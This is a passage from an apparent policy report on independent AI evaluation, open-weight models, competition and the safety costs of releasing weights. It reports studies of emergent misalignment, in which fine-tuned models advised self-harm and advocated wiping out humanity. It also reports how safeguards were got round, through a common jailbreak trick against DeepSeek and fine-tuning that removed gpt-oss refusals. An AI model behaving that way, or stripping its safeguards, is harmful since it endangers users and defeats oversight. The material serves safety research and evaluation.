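Audits also go out of date, because a company may change its model, filters or staff rules within weeks of a favorable report. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews.

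Several contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, where Miles Brundage works. They know the practical problems well but would also benefit if companies had to buy more auditing. Their scheme needs a body other than the auditor to determine which level an audit reached, and no such body exists yet.

### Which countries can evaluate at all?

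The evaluators in these disputes are nearly all American or British. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, ask what happens to everyone else. They consider an evaluator independent only if it is free from the developer's influence and can run and repeat its own tests, even after a grant or an access agreement ends.

One study of twelve projects on AI in Africa between 2022 and 2025 examined who decided what each evaluation tested and how, and who controlled the computers, data, funding and access to models. African researchers often supplied data, knowledge of languages and test questions, while institutions elsewhere controlled the equipment and the overall method. Those who designed an evaluation but didn't control what it ran on had partial independence at most.

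Adan and colleagues looked at three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes to see whether the pattern was limited to Africa. Kenya is the network's only African member. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated material into Kiswahili, helped analyse the cybersecurity results and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and the published record shows no sign that Kenya ran any of the models.

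Most of the other members are wealthy, but the work was divided in a similar way, with the institutes that led each exercise also running the models. The EU's AI Office had the opposite role to Kenya's and ran tests that others had designed. The division therefore seems to come partly from how the network organises its tests, though money plainly matters too. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power.

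The study relies on published documents, so it may have missed unrecorded work in Kenya, and its twelve projects can't represent all of Africa. Its way of scoring independence is still useful elsewhere. It treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while the grant lasts, but free credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. By that standard, METR's free use of Anthropic's models limits its independence too. METR can pay for some testing with donations it receives, but a Kenyan team that found a dangerous failure in Kiswahili might need someone else's computers and permission to check whether the next version had fixed it.

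## What can researchers do with open models that they cannot do with closed ones?

A Kenyan team that wanted to retest an open-weight model in Kiswahili could download the weights, keep a copy and run exactly the same model five years later. It could also inspect the model's activations and retrain it. The team would still need powerful computers, but no company could refuse it permission. With a closed model, the team could do only what the developer allowed, for as long as the developer kept the model available.

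### The scientific case for open models

In *Open generative AI models are a way forward for science*, published in the journal Nature within months of ChatGPT's launch, the political scientist Arthur Spirling (2023) warned that a second team repeating a study of a closed model could not know whether the training data was still the same or whether the company would still support the model. He argued that researchers therefore needed models that were "not dependent on a corporation's favours" (quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Open Source Large Language Models*). He wanted large publicly funded collaborations, like the particle physics laboratory CERN, to build them, and expected scientists to adopt them as they had adopted free statistical software.

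Scientists have followed this advice only in part. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* cites surveys showing that research with closed models is common and in many cases growing. Open models have improved a great deal, however. Spirling's example in 2023 was the model BLOOM, while researchers can now choose among Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and K2-Horizon, all of which come with training data. Two research services, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, give scientists free access to the internals of widely used open models, so they don't need to own the hardware.

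*How Open Must Language Models be* argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that aims to predict or explain a model's behaviour or compare it fairly with other models, partly because of unannounced updates and hidden filters. Closed models are still suitable for some research. One harmful reply proves that a model can produce it, and the validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on which model wrote it. Someone studying how ChatGPT affects its users should study ChatGPT.

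Closed models also give researchers less to measure. To test whether a model has some grasp of the physical world, a researcher can describe a camper who forgot a pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something else, then compare the probabilities the model gives to "leaves", which would work, and "water", which would not. Anyone with the weights can do this for any pair of words. Someone who sees only the model's text gets its preferred word, perhaps "clothes", and learns nothing about the other two. Asking the model for the probabilities doesn't help, because it has no access to them.

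### Why does narrow training make a model misbehave broadly?

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which Betley's team called "emergent misalignment". *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated wiping out humanity.

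The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley's team picked after seeing the results, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance.

Betley's team could discover the effect in a closed model because OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4o. Finding the cause was harder because customers could not see the model's activations. OpenAI's researchers could, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues examined them in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning,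 then artificially strengthened these to see which ones made GPT-4o misbehave.

The most influential feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers triggered this imitation. The feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, before their behavioural tests detected any misalignment. Fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the misalignment.

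Outsiders could not repeat this work on GPT-4o, but they could look for similar causes in open models. Wang and colleagues cite a study that produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 500 million weights. A training run for such an experiment takes only 20 to 75 minutes on a single data-centre chip, according to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026).

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026), from a university in Lahore, studied Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model with about 3 billion weights. They trained one copy on harmful medical advice, another on risky financial advice and a third on dangerous advice about extreme sports. For 50 prompts, they recorded each copy's internal activations as it processed a good reply and a bad one. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction that they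 associated with misbehaviour.

Next, Haseeb and Tahir looked for the attention heads that pushed the model in that direction. These components carry information from one part of a text to another. For each of 368 heads in each retrained copy, they inserted the head's output into the original model and measured how far the internal state moved. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies. If each top five were drawn at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be less than one in a thousand.

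Finally, they replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned replies before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is good evidence that the five heads help cause the misbehaviour, since replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The last test used only nine prompts, though. In the medical copy, more than half the misaligned replies remained, so other parts of the model must matter too.

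Open models also let researchers follow emergent misalignment as it develops during training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved frequent checkpoints while they trained open models on insecure code. The models learned most of the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early prevented it while the model kept at least 90 per cent of what it would have learned. They had no access to intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they trained it more gently instead, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

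Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. Some point to personas, others to the intentions implied by the training data, and others to the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues note that these explanations are hard to compare because each rests on different models, data and settings. So they trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets with a single procedure and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. Models with almost the same overall rate of misbehaviour often misbehaved in quite different ways, so explaining the overall rate alone would miss much of what changed.

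### How to check which model a provider is running

Many customers use open-weight models through a hosting company because they lack the hardware. The host can save money by storing each weight less precisely, which may make the model worse, and customers may not notice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test that compares the host's replies with those of the published weights:

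1. Choose a set of prompts. In the main test, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia.
2. Run the published weights and collect about ten replies to each prompt, then collect the same number from the host.
3. Take pairs of replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same character.
4. Average these counts for pairs from the published weights (A), pairs from the host (B) and mixed pairs with one reply from each (C). The distance between the two models is A + B − 2C.
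5. Work out how large a distance chance alone would produce, by repeatedly drawing both sets of replies from the published weights. If the host's distance is larger than almost all of these, the host is probably running something different.

Suppose two replies from the published weights match at 100 positions on average, two replies from the host at 120, and one reply from each at 95. The distance is 100 + 120 − (2 × 95), or 30. If the host were running the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero.

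In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test detected altered models in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The alterations included lower precision and watermarks, which are hidden patterns that identify text as a model's output. For the real audit, Gao and colleagues lowered the false alarm rate to 1 per cent. They also accepted two common levels of precision and flagged a service only if it differed from both.

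In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 services from nine companies that offered versions of Meta's Llama. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model. Each audit cost less than $1. A service that differs from the published weights isn't always worse, and the distance was only moderately related to accuracy on programming problems. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The researchers disclosed this and said they had not shared the work with any of the companies before publication.

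Nobody outside OpenAI can run this test on GPT-6 Astra, because the second step requires the weights. Outsiders can monitor Astra for changes, but they can't check whether it is the version OpenAI evaluated. They can also compare unofficial resellers with OpenAI's own service, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did when it found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave detectably different answers from the official model. But that comparison can't verify the official service itself. If OpenAI reduced the precision of its own model, a reseller that passed on the replies unchanged would still pass.

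### The US government's tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests closed American models by agreement with their developers, but it can test Chinese open-weight models without asking. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers instead of using the Beijing company's service. It checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

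CAISI could then check Z.ai's claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test. Z.ai had published no results on cyberattacks or safeguards, so CAISI produced some. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software.

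CAISI (2026) also got worse results for DeepSeek V4 Pro than DeepSeek had reported. By DeepSeek's figures, the model matched American models about two months old, while by CAISI's it matched one about eight months old. On GPQA Diamond, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On CAISI's private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 and Opus 4.6 scored 60. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that suited its model, or trained on material close to the public questions. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them because V4 Pro did badly.

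Critics have objected more to the politics around these reports than to the measurements. CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, found that the company's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In CAISI's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that a Republican congressman hoped the evaluation would build support for banning DeepSeek from government devices.

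In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objected that the report didn't distinguish between using DeepSeek's app, which sends users' prompts to servers in China, and running the downloaded weights, which sends nothing. This is a fair point about privacy and is relevant to a ban, but it doesn't address the findings about the model itself. Just Security notes that a Chinese model on an American computer may still deny that the Tiananmen Square massacre happened.

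CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI, so readers have reason to want its results checked. Anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and repeat the public tests, but not the private ones, which produced some of the least flattering results. CAISI's later reports do include findings that favour the Chinese developers. V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the public attacks CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2 with instructions hidden in emails or documents.

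CAISI and the UK's AISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their cyberattack tests, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

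### Tracing an answer to its training text

CAISI could not check whether its public test questions were in DeepSeek's training data, because DeepSeek, like most open-weight developers, had published the weights without the data. With a fully open model, researchers can search the data directly.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, built a tool that links the output of its OLMo models to trillions of tokens of training text (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). It uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows each one. Software can search the index by repeatedly halving the remaining entries, so about 40 comparisons are enough for a trillion tokens.

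*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a model's short biography of Celine Dion. For each word in the biography, OLMoTrace finds the longest passage starting there that also appears word for word in the training data, then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. The remaining matches include Dion's date of birth and a passage about her winning the Eurovision Song Contest in 1988. A reader can open the original documents and see whether the model repeated a reliable source, a mistaken one or someone's private information.

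OLMoTrace finds only exact copies. If a model reproduces code but renames the variables, each new name breaks the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on such code once the passage was longer than 15 tokens. A match also doesn't prove that a particular document caused the answer, since thousands of pages may contain the same phrase. To test whether it did, researchers could remove the passage from the training data and train the model again, which is practical only for small models or short stretches of training. They would need the developer's code as well as the data.

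### Do findings on open models hold for closed ones?

The main objection to this research is that the best closed models are more capable than the open ones, and that researchers often study small open models because they are cheap. A result from a model with 3 billion weights may not apply to Claude or GPT.

Some results carry over between open and closed models. Attacks built on open models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Researchers found emergent misalignment first in GPT-4o and then in many open models. In both GPT-4o and small open models, they also found directions in the activations that they could use to increase or reduce the misbehaviour.

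But Schreiber and Goldstein also provide some of the best evidence for the objection. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. If Betley's team had tried insecure code only on small open models, it might have found little and not investigated further.

Training data matters as well as model size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another team's finding that Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42 per cent after training on bad medical advice. The tests also differ, because Schreiber and Goldstein counted only the harm beyond what training on secure code had caused, a stricter standard than counting every bad reply.

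The objection that open models are too small applies less to the largest ones. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, showed the strongest effect of the 12 models. But few university teams can afford to retrain a model that big, so the open models most similar to frontier models are also the hardest to study.

How well a finding transfers also depends on how specific it is. The three attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir identified in Qwen2.5-3B have no exact equivalents in GPT-4o. The broader idea that a few components produce much of the misbehaviour could still be true of both models. If a company sells fine-tuning for its closed model, outsiders can test predictions about the model's behaviour, as Schreiber and Goldstein did with GPT-4o. They need the company's help to test predictions about the model's internals.

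### What published weights leave out

Even researchers who understood GLM-5.2's weights perfectly would not know why Z.ai chose its training data, whether anyone at the company objected to the release, or which safety tests it ran and decided not to publish. A fully open project such as K2-Horizon documents far more of its work, but readers still depend on its developers to record their decisions honestly.

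The weights also don't show how a company runs its own service. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results from its tests of the downloaded models, particularly on safeguards.

Outsiders also cannot learn from published weights how a developer uses AI internally or what its unreleased models can do. METR needed interviews and company data to study these questions at Anthropic, and it would need the same at DeepSeek. If one of Moonshot's models had broken into another company's systems during development, the published weights of Kimi K3 would contain no log of it.

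## Do open alternatives put pressure on closed developers?

Open weights can't show outsiders what happens inside OpenAI or Anthropic, but open models might still restrain both companies by competing with them. They could do so in three ways:

- Customers can leave a closed developer. They will do so only if an open model is good enough for their work, affordable to run and easy to switch to.
- Outsiders can test what closed developers say is possible, or how much it costs. For this, the open model has to be close to the closed ones in ability, and others need a way to check its costs.
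- No single company decides who may use the technology. This holds only if people have computers to run the weights on, and if somebody keeps releasing better weights.

### What changed after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. The computing used to train R1's base model reportedly cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, compared with the $79 million that Stanford's AI Index had estimated for GPT-4. Between 24 and 27 January, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 17 per cent as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips.

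Anyone could download DeepSeek's R1 and measure how well it worked and how much computing power it needed to run. That made it hard to argue that only a very expensive closed model could reason as well as R1. The reported training cost was weaker evidence, because the figure came mostly from DeepSeek and later analyses cast doubt on it.

Closed developers seemed to respond to R1 in several ways over the following months. Price cuts are the hardest of these to attribute to it. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* notes that the cost of GPT-4-level ability fell by around 90 per cent in the 16 months after GPT-4's release, well before R1 appeared. The school's economic model does predict that a closed developer facing cheap open rivals will cut prices for mid-range users, who are the most tempted to leave. But prices at the top did not collapse. Anthropic charged $15 per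 million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when R1 came out and $50 for the far more capable Claude Fable 5 in July 2026.

The timing more strongly suggests pressure from open models in the case of visible reasoning. OpenAI had hidden the raw reasoning of its o-series models, while R1 showed its own. Less than three weeks after R1's release, OpenAI began to show more of o3-mini's reasoning (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*), though users still got only a summary, according to iClarified.

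The best evidence that open rivals changed a closed developer's plans is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote in an online discussion that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on releasing weights, but that changing this was not its highest priority (Willison reproduces the remark). When gpt-oss came out, he told reporters that without it the world would have been built mostly on Chinese open models. He said this "was a factor in our decision, for sure", though not the only one (NDTV).

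OpenAI gave away fairly little when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, one of the company's smaller commercial models, on core reasoning tests. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5 and kept its weights private. On Epoch AI's combined benchmark index, the larger gpt-oss model scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI described its open models as a complement to its paid ones, which it recommended to developers who wanted built-in tools or support for more than text.

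### Are open models good enough to switch to?

Open models have stayed close behind closed ones since R1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap at four months in May 2026, compared with about three in October 2025. In October 2026, the best open-weight model for hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed model had reached six or seven months earlier.

The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by a team that runs its own benchmark, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch AI's overall figure, the gap would be nearly eight months, the same as CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through hosting companies whose mistakes lower the models' scores.

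An open model eight months behind the best closed models may still be good enough for most customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. Customers' threat to switch to open models is therefore more credible now than it was in 2025.

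So far, though, lower prices alone have not led most customers to leave closed developers. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one interface. Open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar benchmark results, yet always accounted for less than 30 per cent of the tokens processed. Their share grew until August 2025 and then shrank.

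These figures predate Kimi K3 and leave out companies that run open models on their own machines. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to closed models. But switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so the low share of open models there suggests that they put limited pressure on closed developers. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the marketplace at some point in 2025, which suggests that closed developers face at least as much competition from one another as from open models.

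Demirer and colleagues also found that more than half of the firms using Microsoft's cloud service used only one model in a typical month. Most of the others used one model for over 90 per cent of their work. Taboga suggests that customers may not switch because a closed model comes bundled with software they already use, because switching takes effort, or because they trust the supplier's contracts. In the eighteen months after R1, use of open models rose sharply, but use of closed models grew too.

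Kimi K3 was a more capable rival than R1 but less disruptive. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used so many tokens that running one large set of tests cost only 29 per cent less ($2,437 compared with $3,443). K3 also generated text less than half as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. Demand still exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company had to stop taking new subscribers temporarily.

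### What it costs to run a large open model

Customers who don't want to depend on Moonshot's servers can run the weights themselves. Running a small model yourself is cheap. The smaller gpt-oss model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have, and the larger one fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1,400 gigabytes, so a customer needs 18 of those chips just to hold the model, and more to process long documents for many users. A company that rented 24 chips at $2 an hour each would pay about $420,000 a year, enough to buy 28 billion tokens of output from Moonshot. To break even on output alone, it would have to generate nearly 900 tokens a second, day and night, and it would also need engineers to keep the system running.

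Most customers are therefore better off paying a hosting company. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies that ran models for customers in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year. More than 20 of them offered some of the same open models. This competition keeps prices low and lets customers change hosts without changing models. Competition may be weaker for Kimi K3, because Moonshot's licence requires larger hosts to reach an agreement with the company first.

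### Who still holds the power?

Chatham House, a British policy institute, treats concentration of power as a fundamental risk of AI that only wider access and control can reduce. Open weights provide one lasting protection, because a developer can close a customer's account but can't delete a model from the customer's computer.

Widder, Whittaker and West argued in 2024 that openness nevertheless does not change who holds power over computing, data and distribution. In an earlier paper, quoted in Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open*, they describe the necessary computing resources as "scarce, extremely expensive, and concentrated in the hands of a handful of corporations". Those corporations can profit from open models by renting out the machines that run them. Collecting and preparing training data is another bottleneck, which publishing weights does not relieve.

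The market reaction to Kimi K3 fits this argument. From 15 to 17 July 2026, shares in two Chinese developers of open-weight models fell: Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, by 35 per cent and MiniMax by 17 per cent. Futures tied to the value of OpenAI fell 5 per cent and those tied to Anthropic 2 per cent. Taboga warns that these futures may be thinly traded and that other news moved prices that week. Still, investors seem to have thought that a strong new open model threatened other open developers more than it threatened the closed American ones.

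Open models also depend on companies that can stop releasing them. For years, Meta was the leading American company releasing model weights, through its Llama models. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through a paid interface. Anyone who had built on Llama could keep the old versions but had no right to a better one. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus the same way, although Alibaba has released many other Qwen models openly.

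Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in spring 2026, 11 points more than gpt-oss. American companies that want to avoid depending on OpenAI or Anthropic may therefore depend on DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai for new versions. They could also lose access if the American or Chinese government intervened. According to China's commerce ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups have urged Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

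Public money could make open models less dependent on company strategy, but the sums are small. The BigScience research collaboration trained BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, on a French public supercomputer with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. The European Union's OpenEuroLLM project began in 2025 with a total budget of €37.4 million, about a fifth of what Google spent on computing to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra, according to an estimate by Stanford's AI Index. In the United States, the National Science Foundation promised $75 million over five years for open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, added $77 million, just over half of this public project's total support.

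### The dispute over distillation

Some developers' training methods also call the independence of open models into question. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher" model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and made 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

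Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. The agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

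China's commerce ministry had already rejected similar accusations in July as baseless. It argued that Chinese models come out very soon after leading American ones and are ahead in some abilities. It also accused Washington of double standards, claiming that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. In private talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, Reuters reports.

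Borrowing goes both ways. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. This doesn't answer the main American complaint, which is about collecting a closed model's answers against its owner's terms, not about using published weights under their licence.

The two sides disagree most about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The documents Reuters found show that distillation is widespread, but a project with 10,750 examples can't explain a model as capable as Kimi K3. The ministry's point about release dates doesn't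 settle the question either, because a developer could have distilled earlier American models.

If the American view is right, open models put less independent pressure on closed developers than they seem to. A low training cost would be misleading if it left out the cost of building the teacher model, and the gap might widen if American companies found a way to stop the copying. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

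Competition from R1 may have led OpenAI to show more reasoning, but fear that competitors will copy their models through distillation gives closed developers a reason to reveal less. In 2025 Google replaced the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a summary, and software developers complained that they could no longer work out why the model had failed. Google called the change cosmetic. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that raw reasoning is useful to competitors for distillation, so hiding it protects a company's lead.

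### Does competition make AI safer or only faster?

Competition can improve safety when customers notice the harm. A company whose AI agent deletes its files can move to another supplier, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent such accidents. But customers can't easily tell which model is more likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon, and most of the victims would not be customers. Strict safeguards may even drive some customers away. A security firm whose legitimate work keeps triggering Claude's filters could switch to GLM-5.2, which did not refuse to build working attacks in CAISI's tests.

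Competition also gives developers less time. Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* reports that, after R1, Altman said OpenAI would keep making better models but have "less of a lead" than in previous years. If a closed developer is four months ahead, the 20 business days that the European code suggests for outside testing would take nearly a quarter of its lead. According to Taboga, American companies quickly released products in response to Kimi K3.

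Faster releases don't prove that companies tested less. If R1 had made OpenAI cut back on testing, outside evaluators should have had less time with its models afterwards, but METR had more than three times as long with GPT-5 as with o1-preview, which came out before R1. UK AISI had much less time with Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic was also competing with OpenAI and Google by then, and nothing in the published record links the short test to pressure from open models.

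## What are the safety costs of releasing weights, and can they be reduced?

Anthropic can close the account of a customer who uses Claude to attack a hospital, but if the attacker has downloaded GLM-5.2, Z.ai can do nothing about it and will probably never find out. The same lack of control benefits everyone who relies on open weights, including researchers and customers who want an alternative to closed models.

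### What a developer gives up

Releasing weights is irreversible, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out. A developer can ask a site such as Hugging Face to remove the files, but people who already have them can keep them and pass them on. The developer can also publish a safer version. But *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) says that developers can't make anyone switch, and that people who want to exploit a flaw have good reason to keep the old version.

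The developer also becomes less able to monitor how people use the model, because nobody else can see what a user does with it on a private computer. Companies that host open models know which model each customer runs, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, but an attacker can avoid it by running the weights elsewhere. The same privacy lets a hospital analyse patient records without sending them to anyone.

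Finally, users can remove the safeguards. Filters are separate software, so users can leave them out, and fine-tuning can undo refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) brought the refusal rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss close to zero while preserving its general abilities. Customers who fine-tune a closed model can weaken its safeguards too, but the company can refuse to run the fine-tuning or delete the resulting model.

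### How much risk does a release add?

A model that repeats what an encyclopaedia says about anthrax adds little danger, even without safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose to assess marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools, information and closed models already allow. Their framework has six steps, which they apply to the use of AI to find security flaws in software:

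1. **Identify the threat.** Individual hackers, small groups or governments could use a model to find flaws and then exploit them.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to guard against them all.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Organisations use several layers of protection, run the same tools on their own software and pay outsiders to report flaws.
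4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this purpose. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably tell criminals from defenders, since both search for flaws.
5. **Consider how easily defenders can respond.** They can use AI as well, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
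6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly favour attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then run it on a laptop or phone. Several incidents had already caused clear harm.

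The researchers also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete. Those six may be correct, but they didn't establish by themselves that open models made society less safe. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't deal with dangers nobody has foreseen and doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

Each release also raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a novice using the best open model has a 10 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task, and each new model adds three percentage points. After ten releases the chance is 40 per cent, although each developer could truthfully say that its model had added little. Wallace and colleagues relied partly on a marginal comparison to support the release of gpt-oss, but they warned of this problem and advised developers to consider the absolute risk too.

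### Should developers keep the most capable models closed?

Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They worried mainly about biological and chemical weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, and thought that models at the time had probably not reached the most dangerous level.

They accept that open-source software has usually helped defenders more than attackers, because many people can find and fix its flaws, but they expect highly capable AI to be different. Attackers can add dangerous abilities through fine-tuning, and access to the weights helps them find ways to exploit a model. Flaws in a model take a lot of time and money to investigate, and are often harder to fix than a faulty line of code. Even when a developer finds a fix, it may never reach the products that others have built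 on the model.

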